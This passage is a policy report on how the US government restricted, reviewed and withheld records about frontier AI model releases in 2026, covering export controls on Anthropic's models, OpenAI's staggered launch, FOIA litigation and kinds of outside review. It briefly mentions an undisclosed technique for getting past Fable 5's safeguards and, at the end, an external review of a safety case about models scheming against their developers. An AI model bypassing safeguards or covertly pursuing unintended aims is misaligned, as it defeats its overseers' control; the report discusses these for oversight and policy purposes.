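On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. He wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that the department had evaluated the risk of diversion and considered the safeguards appropriate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He didn't explain what the progress was. Fable 5 stayed under control for four more days, although it had stronger safeguards. Restoring Mythos first makes sense if the government worried mainly about who could use the models, because it had approved the organisations on the Mythos list but couldn't approve Fable's public users in the same way.

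Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick, in his third letter, gave Anthropic's commitments as the basis for the decision. The company had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose any malicious activity involving the models, and work with the government on releasing current and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

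Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Anthropic gave a more technical account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It said it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests. It also said that it had tested several less capable models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. It added that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong".

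CAISI published no report of these tests, so the public has only Anthropic's summary of them. Kessler pointed to CAISI when asked about the analysis, but if CAISI thought highly of both the old and new safeguards, its results don't explain why Commerce imposed the controls. The two accounts could both be true if CAISI found the safeguards strong overall while other officials worried about one gap. Baran mentions concerns among reviewers at the National Security Agency (NSA). Even a one-page summary from CAISI could have cleared this up.

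| When | Who gave the reason | In what form | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Lutnick | Private letter, later leaked | Risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models |
| 12 June | Officials, according to Anthropic | Verbal | A way around Fable 5's safeguards |
| Mid-June | Unnamed officials | Comments to journalists | The same workaround, and Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to it |
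| 26 June | Lutnick | Private letter, seen by journalists | Progress in talks and appropriate safeguards |
| 30 June | Lutnick | Letter to Anthropic | Anthropic's commitments and a new evaluation of the risk |
| 30 June | Lutnick | Public post on X | "Alignment" with US interests |
| July | Kessler | Testimony to Congress | The government's evaluation of the risk of spreading the model |

Mike Sexton of the think tank Third Way complained that the administration hadn't explained why it lifted the controls or what had made the model safe (*Check Before Launch*, 2026). That slightly overstates the case, because Lutnick did cite Anthropic's commitments, though a promise to report future problems doesn't show that the present safeguards work.

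### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*.

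The public learned the government's reasons from an unnamed source cited by Axios. The source said GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure companies had adequate safeguards for such powerful models. Axios also reported that Lutnick had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted to know that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

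OpenAI confirmed the request when it launched the model on 26 June. It said it had shown officials its plans and the model's abilities and, "at their request", was starting with trusted partners whose names it had shared with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, explain that OpenAI proposed customers and the government gave feedback. Officials published no criteria for choosing these customers, and a company they rejected had no way to appeal.

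OpenAI was more open about its own assessment. It said that the flagship version, Sol, hadn't reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol had found the beginnings of an attack but hadn't produced one that worked. A reader could compare that result with OpenAI's published threshold. "Mythos-like" is much harder to use as a standard, because it could refer to a score on one test, a general impression of the model's skill, or the considerable trouble Mythos had recently caused the government.

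In July an unnamed source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a general launch, after more CAISI tests and meetings with the company's technical staff. A White House official disputed this in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop*, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

That may be legally correct, since no statute required OpenAI to wait. But it also means that neither side has to explain the delay, because OpenAI can say it limited the release at the government's request and the government can say OpenAI made the decision. Neither published what CAISI's additional tests found or what had changed since June to make a general release acceptable.

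### A review framework that the government didn't publish

President Trump signed an order for a more regular process on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's first letter. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to do two things.

The first task was to develop classified benchmarks for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials. The second task was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers, under which a developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the 30-day window comes before a limited release to trusted partners, whom officials can help choose, so the general public may have to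 wait longer than 30 days.

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details about its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The government had classified the benchmarks and the threshold. It had left the framework itself unclassified but did not publish it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

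The next day, officials briefed a handful of companies and told them the framework would stay private. They also planned a public event to promote it. The White House didn't answer when Semafor asked why it was keeping the document private. There can be security reasons to keep a threshold secret, but they are weaker for a document the government chose not to classify. Classification is for information whose release could be expected to damage national security.

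Semafor reported concern in the industry that the secrecy might discourage companies left out of the briefing from volunteering for review. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework. A lawsuit also seeks its release.

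The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the secret threshold. They can ask about a particular model, but the answer helps only a little with the next one. Suppose officials told the developer of the invented model Heron, which solved 14% of the developer's intrusion tasks, that the model wasn't covered, and later said that a successor solving 24% was. If the government's tests resembled its own, the developer could guess that the threshold lay between those scores, but the public wouldn't have even that information.

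Reviewers might also miss dangerous models. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks. Outsiders can't assess the last two problems without seeing the framework and the criteria.

The framework was still unpublished in September, CBS News reported. The administration turned instead to the one-page White House Accord, which six companies signed on 29 September, promising internal controls and outside audits. President Trump called this "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). He also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report on AI's risks and opportunities due in about February 2027.

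On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. The companies are to hire external auditors by the end of the year, and their board committees will aim to meet by 31 January to review compliance (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The dates don't commit the government to publishing the framework or explaining its own decisions, and by early December there was no clear sign that it had done either or had changed the August document.

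### Does a voluntary review work as licensing?

A licensing system requires permission before someone acts and penalises those who act without it. The executive order's section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. That limit applies only to that section, and another part of the order leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, including the export controls that Commerce used against Anthropic.

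Critics think the voluntary review and the export controls together amount to licensing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", and Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor" one. Ball complained that this informal system had no consistent rules, no firm limits on state power and no public transparency.

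The best evidence for their view is Kessler's testimony at the July hearing, where Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that developers now understand what could happen if they ignore the path in the executive order, because the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of their models. Kessler was no longer describing a purely voluntary process, since developers who stay out could face these restrictions. Ropes & Gray had predicted milder pressure, in which a voluntary standard gradually becomes what everyone expects once most large companies follow it.

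The Anthropic case is weaker evidence than it first appears, because Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before releasing it, so Commerce wasn't punishing it for refusing a review. Commerce issued its order after a specific report about the model's safeguards and withdrew it 18 days later. OpenAI described its staggered release as voluntary but said this shouldn't become the long-term default. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, so it is hard to know how free it felt to refuse.

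In one way, the informal process gives companies less protection than a licence would. A licence holder can normally rely on the licence until the authority revokes it through a set procedure. If Anthropic did receive approval for Fable 5, that approval didn't stop the government from forcing the model offline three days later.

### What administrative law requires

Most federal agencies have to give reasons under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Four of its duties are relevant to model releases:

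- Before an agency makes a binding general rule, it must usually publish a proposal, consider comments and explain the basis and purpose of the final version.
- When it refuses a written application, it must promptly state its grounds, at least briefly.
- Before it suspends a licence, it must usually tell the holder in writing which facts or conduct justify the suspension and allow time to put things right. It can skip this step when public safety requires.
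- If someone sues, it must defend its decision on its original grounds, as in *Chenery*, and connect the evidence to the result, as in *State Farm*.

If the last duty had applied to Lutnick's letter, Commerce would have had to explain why a risk involving military intelligence in certain countries justified excluding the British and the Canadians. It would also have had to respond to Anthropic's claim that other models, which Commerce took no action against, could do the same things.

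In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress exempted export control decisions from the main requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on court review, except in some penalty cases. The usual justification is that officials may need to act quickly on intelligence they can't reveal.

The export rules contain a smaller duty to give reasons, which applies when BIS intends to refuse a licence. If Anthropic had applied for one and BIS had intended to refuse, the bureau would have had to tell the company the legal basis and, as far as national security allowed, the specific considerations behind the refusal. The duty did not apply because Commerce had only told Anthropic that it needed a licence. Any explanation would also have gone to Anthropic, not to the public.

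Courts can still consider whether officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them, though such claims rarely succeed. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on this ground in June. Its case looks stronger than most, because BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving someone remote access to software isn't an export. Mayer Brown adds that a pending bill would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that legislators didn't think it already had that power. But Commerce lifted the controls a week after the customer sued, so a court may decide there is nothing left to rule on. Even a judgment for the customer would establish only that Commerce lacked the power to impose the controls, not why it imposed them.

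Voluntary arrangements avoid the duties more simply. Under the 1946 act, a court can normally review an agency's action only if the action is final and has legal consequences, a test the Supreme Court set out in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). A request that a company can legally refuse doesn't obviously qualify. The executive order also states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Because the government classified its benchmarks, they won't go through the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards.

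Judges don't always accept that an informal government request is voluntary. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of objectionable publications and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A developer could try a similar argument, but that case was about censorship, and it is not clear how far the ruling extends to requests about cybersecurity. A company that hopes for quick approval of its next model also has good reason not to sue.

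### Proposals for a statutory process

In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". After the controls ended, it called for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since proposed five elements for AI legislation, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #197* in early December.

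The company also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards is. Under their draft, the rating depends on how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could discover it. A government could use such a scale to state the score at which it would act, then compare each new finding with that score. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first criterion. But officials might later use the scale to judge the companies that are drafting it, so the government would need to check it before adopting it.

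Kessler defended the administration's more flexible approach at the hearing. He said he expected the government to develop more rules on model releases, but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". Flexibility has some value here, because Commerce acted within days of learning about a possible weakness in a model already in public use, and a slower procedure might not have allowed that. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of transparent rules that apply to everyone.

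Urgency can justify delaying an explanation, but it is a poor argument for never giving one. Once Anthropic had dealt with the reported technique, Commerce could have published a summary of its concerns and what had changed, without the details that might help an attacker.

Sexton wants Congress to make reviews mandatory. Under his proposal, a developer could not release a frontier model that failed an evaluation. The evaluations would draw on classified information where necessary but be as transparent as practical, and decisions to block a model would be temporary and reversible where possible. CAISI could run the process, though he thinks it would need at least $100 million a year, compared with its current $15 million. The government could instead license private auditors to run it.

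The FRONTIER Act, a bill that representatives from both parties introduced in July, takes the second approach. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the model. Sexton points out that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand whether a model should be released. The bill also leaves the power to stop a model with the office that sent Anthropic the June letters.

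A new statute wouldn't necessarily produce better explanations. The statute Lutnick acted under exempted him from most of the duty to explain himself. If Congress created a separate review process for AI models, the agency in charge would have the ordinary duties to give reasons unless Congress exempted it too.

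## Requests for government records

Officials gave few public reasons for their decisions about AI models in 2026, but outsiders can ask for the records behind those decisions. The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives almost anyone, American or not, a right to the records of federal agencies, subject to nine exemptions. In August 2026 Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, used the act to request the government's framework for reviewing new models. Twelve weeks later, after the group had sued, the White House refused to release any of the records it had found.

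### Which records a request can reach

FOIA applies to federal agencies, so nobody can use it to ask OpenAI what its Safety Advisory Group recommended about Astra. But if OpenAI sent that recommendation to CAISI, anyone could request CAISI's copy. In *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the act covers a record if an agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives.

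An agency's right to see a document doesn't make it an agency record. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the government had paid for a study of diabetes treatments and was entitled to the raw data, but had never collected them. The Supreme Court ruled that the data weren't agency records. By the same logic, if a developer keeps the only copy of a safety case and lets officials read it on the developer's computers, outsiders can request only the officials' notes. Developers that worry about disclosure therefore have a reason to show officials their evidence without giving them copies.

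A request also can't recover reasons that nobody wrote down, because FOIA doesn't require agencies to create explanations. Tax Analysts, the publisher that won the 1989 case, has also sued the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) over "data cards" for AI models. But a government watchdog found no testing documents for four of the five AI uses it examined at the IRS, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. Managers said they had checked the data but hadn't prioritised documenting or standardising the procedures.

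FOIA also doesn't cover the president's personal staff or White House units that only advise him. It does cover the two offices that asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. ONCD proposed its first FOIA rules only in March 2026. *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026) affirms ONCD's commitment to "the fullest possible disclosure of records to the public".

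### From the request to the court

A requester has to describe the records but doesn't have to say why they want them. The agency then has 20 working days to decide what it will release, or 30 in unusual circumstances such as a very large search. Handing over the records can take longer. If the records contain a company's commercial information, officials normally tell the company first and give it time to object.

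Requests usually wait in a queue. A requester can ask for expedited processing by showing a compelling need, which for journalists and similar groups means an urgent need to inform the public about something the government is doing. The agency must decide whether to expedite the request within ten calendar days. If it agrees, it must process the request as soon as practicable, but it has no fixed date for finishing.

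When an exemption covers only part of a record, the agency must release the rest if it can reasonably separate it. A requester who is refused can appeal within the agency and then sue. If the agency misses its deadline, the requester can go straight to court. The judge decides afresh whether the exemptions apply, and the agency has to prove that they do.

The requester is at a disadvantage in court because only the government knows what the records contain. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington responded by requiring agencies to list the records they withhold and justify each one. This list, now called a Vaughn index, serves much the same purpose as the explanations California requires developers to give for their redactions. With a Vaughn index, though, a judge can reject an inadequate explanation and can read the records in private to check it. Agencies usually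 produce an index only after someone sues, so a requester who can't afford a lawyer may get only a letter naming the exemptions.

### The exemptions that matter most

Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. Judges rarely question a prediction that disclosure would harm national security, but they can check whether the right official classified the record and followed the rules for doing so.

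Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires secrecy. That statute must either leave officials no discretion over whether to withhold the records or set particular criteria for what they withhold. If it was passed since late 2009, it must also expressly cite the exemption. The Department of Justice keeps a list of statutes that courts have considered under the exemption, including one that covers some training materials on labour relations.

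Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from outside the government. For 45 years, many courts treated information as confidential only if its release would cause certain harms, usually substantial harm to a company's competitive position. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much each shop received from food stamps, and a grocers' trade group fought the release. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is necessary.

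An AI developer can meet this test fairly easily for unpublished test results that it submits under a confidentiality agreement. An aviation case is a discouraging precedent for anyone who wants such results. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, a passengers' group requested the material Boeing had submitted to get the aircraft cleared to fly again. The head of the FAA had promised transparency, but in *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. FAA* (2023) the appeals court in Washington upheld the agency's decision to withhold Boeing's technical information.

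Exemption 5 protects several kinds of internal communication, including lawyers' advice, communications with the president, and the drafts and recommendations that officials exchange before a decision. Protecting drafts and recommendations is meant to help officials advise each other frankly, without expecting their advice to become public. But the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975) that this protection doesn't extend to documents that explain a decision the agency has already made. If the official in charge adopts a staff memo as the explanation, the memo generally loses its protection too. A written statement of reasons is therefore easier to obtain than the drafts and recommendations that preceded it.

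Since 2016, an agency has also had to show that it reasonably foresees harm to an interest the exemption protects. It has to connect that harm to the information it is withholding, so general remarks about frank discussion aren't enough. ONCD's *2025 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026) confirms that the office tells requesters it has considered this standard.

The rule partly revives the harm test that the Supreme Court had dropped for commercial information. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a journalist sought data about a muscular dystrophy drug that the FDA had approved amid controversy. The federal appeals court in New York held that the FDA had to show foreseeable harm to the manufacturer's commercial or financial interests, and found that the agency had done so. The rule doesn't help requesters under Exemption 3, because it doesn't require agencies to release information that another statute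 requires them to keep secret.

### One test report, part by part

Suppose CAISI tests Heron, the invented model with a promised limit of 20% and a published score of 14%, and writes a 40-page report. After the launch, a journalist requests the report.

| Part of the report | Pages | Exemption | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates, purpose and a description of the public tests | 4 | None | Release |
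| The developer's unpublished data, including a 30% score with better tools | 10 | 4 | Withhold, if the developer keeps the data private and CAISI promised confidentiality |
| CAISI's own finding that Heron solves 22% of the tasks | 12 | Probably none | Release, apart from details that would reveal the developer's data |
| Details of a software flaw that a company reported under a cybersecurity law | 2 | 3 | Withhold |
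| A staff recommendation to delay the release by 30 days | 4 | 5 | Withhold the advice but release separable facts |
| Classified annex | 8 | 1 | Withhold the properly classified passages |

The journalist might get about 16 pages and learn that Heron exceeded the developer's limit in government testing. Exemption 4 probably doesn't cover the 22% score because CAISI produced it. The developer could reply that the score reveals how its model performs without safeguards, information it let CAISI see only in confidence. The appeals court accepted a similar argument in the Boeing case, where some of the aviation agency's own comments would have revealed the company's information.

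The published pages wouldn't explain why officials allowed the release after their staff had recommended a delay. If the head of CAISI had written a final memo giving the reasons, the journalist would have a strong claim to its unclassified parts, but a memo that said only "approved" would give the journalist no explanation.

The outcome also depends on which tests CAISI used. If the 22% score came from the government's classified benchmarks for cyberattacks, officials could move the 12 pages of results into the annex, and the journalist would receive only four pages.

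### Protect Democracy asks for the framework

On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) to ONCD, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS. The group asked for the full text of the framework, and for records identifying the companies involved and the government's legal authority. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for information about software vulnerabilities. It requested expedited processing and offered to pay up to $100 if the agencies refused to waive their fees.

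By the end of August it had received no records. El-Mallawany (2026) told the court in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* that BIS and the Treasury hadn't acknowledged the request. The science office had replied that it couldn't accept requests as attachments, so she resent the text in the body of an email. ONCD said it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources.

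ONCD probably doesn't receive many requests. It numbered this one 26-F-142. In December it had assigned 26-F-103 to a request from America First Legal, a conservative legal group, according to the group's court filing (America First Legal, 2026). If ONCD numbers its requests in order, it had received only 39 more in eight months. America First Legal also complained that ONCD had stopped responding. ONCD took less than a week to refuse to expedite the group's request, then sent nothing more before the group sued in February. ONCD therefore doesn't appear to have treated Protect Democracy differently because it criticized the administration or asked about a sensitive subject.

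Protect Democracy sued all four agencies on 1 September, three days before the ordinary 20-day deadline for most of them. It could sue early because FOIA allows a separate challenge over expedited processing. Its *Complaint* (2026) asked for the records and an index of anything withheld by 30 September, when legal protections for companies that share cybersecurity information were due to expire. Congress had to decide whether to renew those protections, and officials had acknowledged that GOLD EAGLE depended on them.

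Protect Democracy also argued that information about the framework could become stale within weeks, because developers keep releasing models and officials may apply the rules again each time. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it warned that officials could use secret rules to favour some companies over others. It offered no direct evidence that they had done so under this framework, though such evidence would have been hard to find without the rules.

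To avoid waiting for a full trial, Protect Democracy filed *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which sought an early order to expedite the records request. Judges don't grant such orders automatically. In April, a judge in the same court refused one to a group seeking the training documents of officials who redacted the Jeffrey Epstein files, according to FOIA Advisor.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. On 15 September they told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four categories:

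- the text of the framework
- records given to AI companies that disclosed the terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE
- documents identifying the "trusted partners" who get early access to models
- records identifying the legal authority for both programmes

On 30 October ONCD sent Protect Democracy a letter on behalf of all four agencies. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the most detailed account of it. The agencies had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page:

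| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

ONCD said it couldn't reasonably separate anything for release. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on its claims by 6 November, and there appears to have been none by early December.

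### How an unclassified framework could become classified

Protect Democracy had told the court that it didn't want classified information. It relied partly on the White House official who had confirmed the framework in August. That official conceded that the framework was unclassified, but said this didn't mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone. Yet by October ONCD was claiming Exemption 1, which applies only to classified information.

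Both positions could be correct. Executive Order 13526, which sets the rules for classification, allows officials to classify a document after someone has requested it. They must consider each document separately, and a senior official must take part in or direct the decision. If that happened here, ONCD should be able to tell the court who classified the framework and when. A judge might also want to know why officials left the seven-page document unclassified in early August but considered it dangerous to release after someone requested it.

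Alternatively, the framework may always have had some classified passages, and the official was describing the rest. The White House had argued that parts of the evaluation process needed to stay secret and that security tests might involve classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*. If only some passages were classified, Exemption 1 would cover only those, and ONCD would need one of its other exemptions to withhold the rest. The official may also have been wrong.

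No public account of the letter shows which of these happened. ONCD wrote that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage" to national security. That phrase doesn't quite match any of the three levels in the executive order: damage, serious damage and exceptionally grave damage.

ONCD will also have to explain what it shared with companies. Protect Democracy alleges that officials gave the framework to selected AI companies, and the list of trusted partners went to the companies by email. Officials may normally share classified information only with people who have a security clearance and need to know it. If they sent either document to ordinary company staff, ONCD would find it harder to argue that they had treated that document as classified.

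### The government's other grounds

For Exemption 3, ONCD relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law requires agencies to withhold "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share with the government under it, such as details of a software vulnerability or a method of blocking an attack. A procedure that officials wrote doesn't sound like either one, and neither does a list of customers. ONCD may be able to show that particular passages contain protected information, but that wouldn't obviously justify withholding all seven pages.

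ONCD's claim under Exemption 4 is stronger. ONCD said it drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that AI companies submitted, and businesses commonly keep such lists private. But officials decided which customers to approve. In *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors* (2010), the appeals court in New York made the Federal Reserve identify banks that had received emergency loans, because the Fed's own lending decisions weren't information obtained from outside the government. Protect Democracy could make the same argument about approvals, although a court in Washington doesn't have to follow that ruling.

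Exemption 5's protection for deliberation is hard to apply to a finished framework, because it mainly covers material that precedes a decision. ONCD also claimed the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents. In *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a judge in Washington rejected a claim of the same privilege and ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign development that officials had distributed widely within the government. If officials shared the AI framework with companies, they distributed it outside the government as well.

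The draft executive order will be harder to obtain because it came before the final order and includes discussion between ONCD and government lawyers about legal authority. Protect Democracy has lost a similar case, over a memo on the legal basis for the 2017 missile strikes on Syria. In 2021 the appeals court in Washington held that the presidential communications privilege protected the whole memo, so the government didn't have to release any part of it.

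The administration made a similar claim in November 2026 about a memo that approved the president's acceptance of a jet from Qatar. A White House official called this "standard procedure" for advice from cabinet secretaries to the president, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration invokes executive privilege to avoid turning over Qatari Air Force* (2026). Executive privilege does often cover such advice. But when the government cites no other record of its legal authority, as with the AI framework, the public can't find out what authority the government believes it has.

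### Requests in the EU and Britain

The EU's access law, Regulation 1049/2001, covers documents that EU institutions receive as well as those they write. It therefore covers a developer's full Model Report to the AI Office, including the developer's reasons for proceeding with a release. EU citizens and residents can request the report, and the Commission has 15 working days to answer, or 30 in exceptional cases. The Commission can refuse in order to protect security, commercial interests, investigations or its own decision-making.

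The EU law, unlike FOIA's Exemption 4, allows disclosure when the public interest outweighs a company's commercial interests. But applicants find it hard to win on this ground. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, sought documents about iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project that developed an AI lie detector for travellers. In 2021 the EU's General Court ruled that officials should have allowed access to some general material on ethics and law, but let them withhold much of the rest to protect the companies involved. The Court of Justice dismissed his appeal in 2023.

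The EU's medicines agency has been more willing to release companies' data, and the Court of Justice supported it in *PTC Therapeutics v. EMA* (2020). The company wanted the agency to presume that a whole clinical study report was confidential. The Court held that the agency didn't have to and that the company had to explain how releasing particular passages would harm it. AI developers may argue that Article 78 of the AI Act justifies a stronger presumption of confidentiality for their reports. If the courts agree, requesters will probably get very little from a Model Report.

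UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to its records. The department has 20 working days to answer a request but can refuse if finding the information would take more than about 24 hours of staff time. It can withhold information that a company gave it in confidence. That exemption wouldn't cover AISI's own test results, which the department could withhold only on other grounds, such as commercial interests or national security. Before withholding information on those grounds, it must weigh the public interest in disclosure. It doesn't have to do this for information from or about the intelligence agencies, which has an absolute exemption.

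A dissatisfied requester can complain to the Information Commissioner without paying a fee or hiring a lawyer. In 2025 *New Scientist* used the British act to obtain the ChatGPT conversations that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had in his official role. The records came from the department that houses AISI. In the United States, the news organisation The War Horse had to sue the Defense Department in September 2026 for records on how senior military officials use generative AI, according to Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership's Records* (2026). Neither case shows whether a government would release a developer's test data.

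### What requests achieve

Despite the refusal, Protect Democracy learned from the index that the framework exists as a seven-page document and that officials were still telling companies about approved partners in mid-September. The index shows that officials kept some control over who got a model first, but it doesn't disprove the White House's claim that companies make their own release decisions.

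The gaps in what the agencies found may be more informative. The index describes no record as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, and the only record the government cited on legal authority was a draft written nine days before the president signed the final order. Either the agencies never wrote these things down in a form that matched the request, or their search missed them. Protect Democracy can ask the court to examine the search, and members of Congress can ask officials directly.

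But such information usually arrives too late to affect a decision about a particular model. Protect Democracy waited 12 weeks for a refusal, even though it sued, and the dispute over the exemptions could last much longer. Its case about the Syria memo took more than four years from the first request to defeat on appeal. The Justice Department first estimated that its review of the memo about the Qatari jet would take more than 600 days, then refused to release it after nearly 18 months, according to Truthout's *DOJ Refuses to Release Memo Justifying Trump's $400 Million Jet*.

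Records can expose a false explanation long after a decision. In the census case, opponents exposed one with internal documents they obtained by suing over the decision. Few people can sue over a voluntary review of an AI model, so for most, access requests may be the only legal way to get the documents.

Non-profit groups and journalists can avoid most processing fees. A court can also order the government to pay a successful requester's legal costs, but the requester first has to find a lawyer who will take the case. Agencies have to search for records, consult companies and defend their refusals. ONCD has a small legal staff and one full-time contract specialist for this work. Publishing a document at the start would save both requesters and agencies the effort. FOIA already requires agencies to publish policy statements they have adopted, even if no one requests them, unless an exemption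 applies.

A court could decide fairly quickly whether the agencies can safely release any of the framework, because a judge can read its seven pages in private and compare them with the claimed exemptions. If the judge ordered full publication, the public would learn the procedure for reviewing models but would still need other records to find out why officials cleared or delayed a particular model.

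## Review by outside experts and auditors

Developers will often show a reviewer what they won't show the public. In early 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about one risk report and got answers, along with passages the company had cut from the public version. Protect Democracy, by contrast, sued four agencies and didn't get a single page. In return for access, reviewers usually accept limits on what they can publish, so the public has to take some of the evidence on trust.

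### Four kinds of review

People use "third-party review" for several different jobs. The invented model Heron, with its promised limit of 20% and its published score of 14%, shows how they differ:

| Kind of review | What the reviewer might do | Part of the decision it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | Rerun the intrusion tasks with better tools and find that Heron solves 22% | The evidence |
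| Reviewing the argument | Ask why the limit is 20% and whether the tasks resemble real attacks | The standard, and the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion |
| Auditing compliance | Check that the company ran every test its framework promised and that the chief risk officer approved the release | Whether the company followed its own policy |
| Investigating an incident | Find out why the safeguards failed after someone used Heron to break into a hospital | Whether the assumptions behind the decision were true |

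A release can do well in one kind of review and badly in another. An auditor could accurately report that Heron's developer followed its framework even if the 20% limit was far too high. A tester could confirm the 14% figure without assessing what it meant.

Government reviewers mostly test models. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, some of them on model versions with weakened safeguards, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). METR does several kinds of review. Its *Updates* show that in 2026 it tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release and reviewed Anthropic's arguments about risk. It also investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

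### A review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer didn't intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined that argument as outside reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

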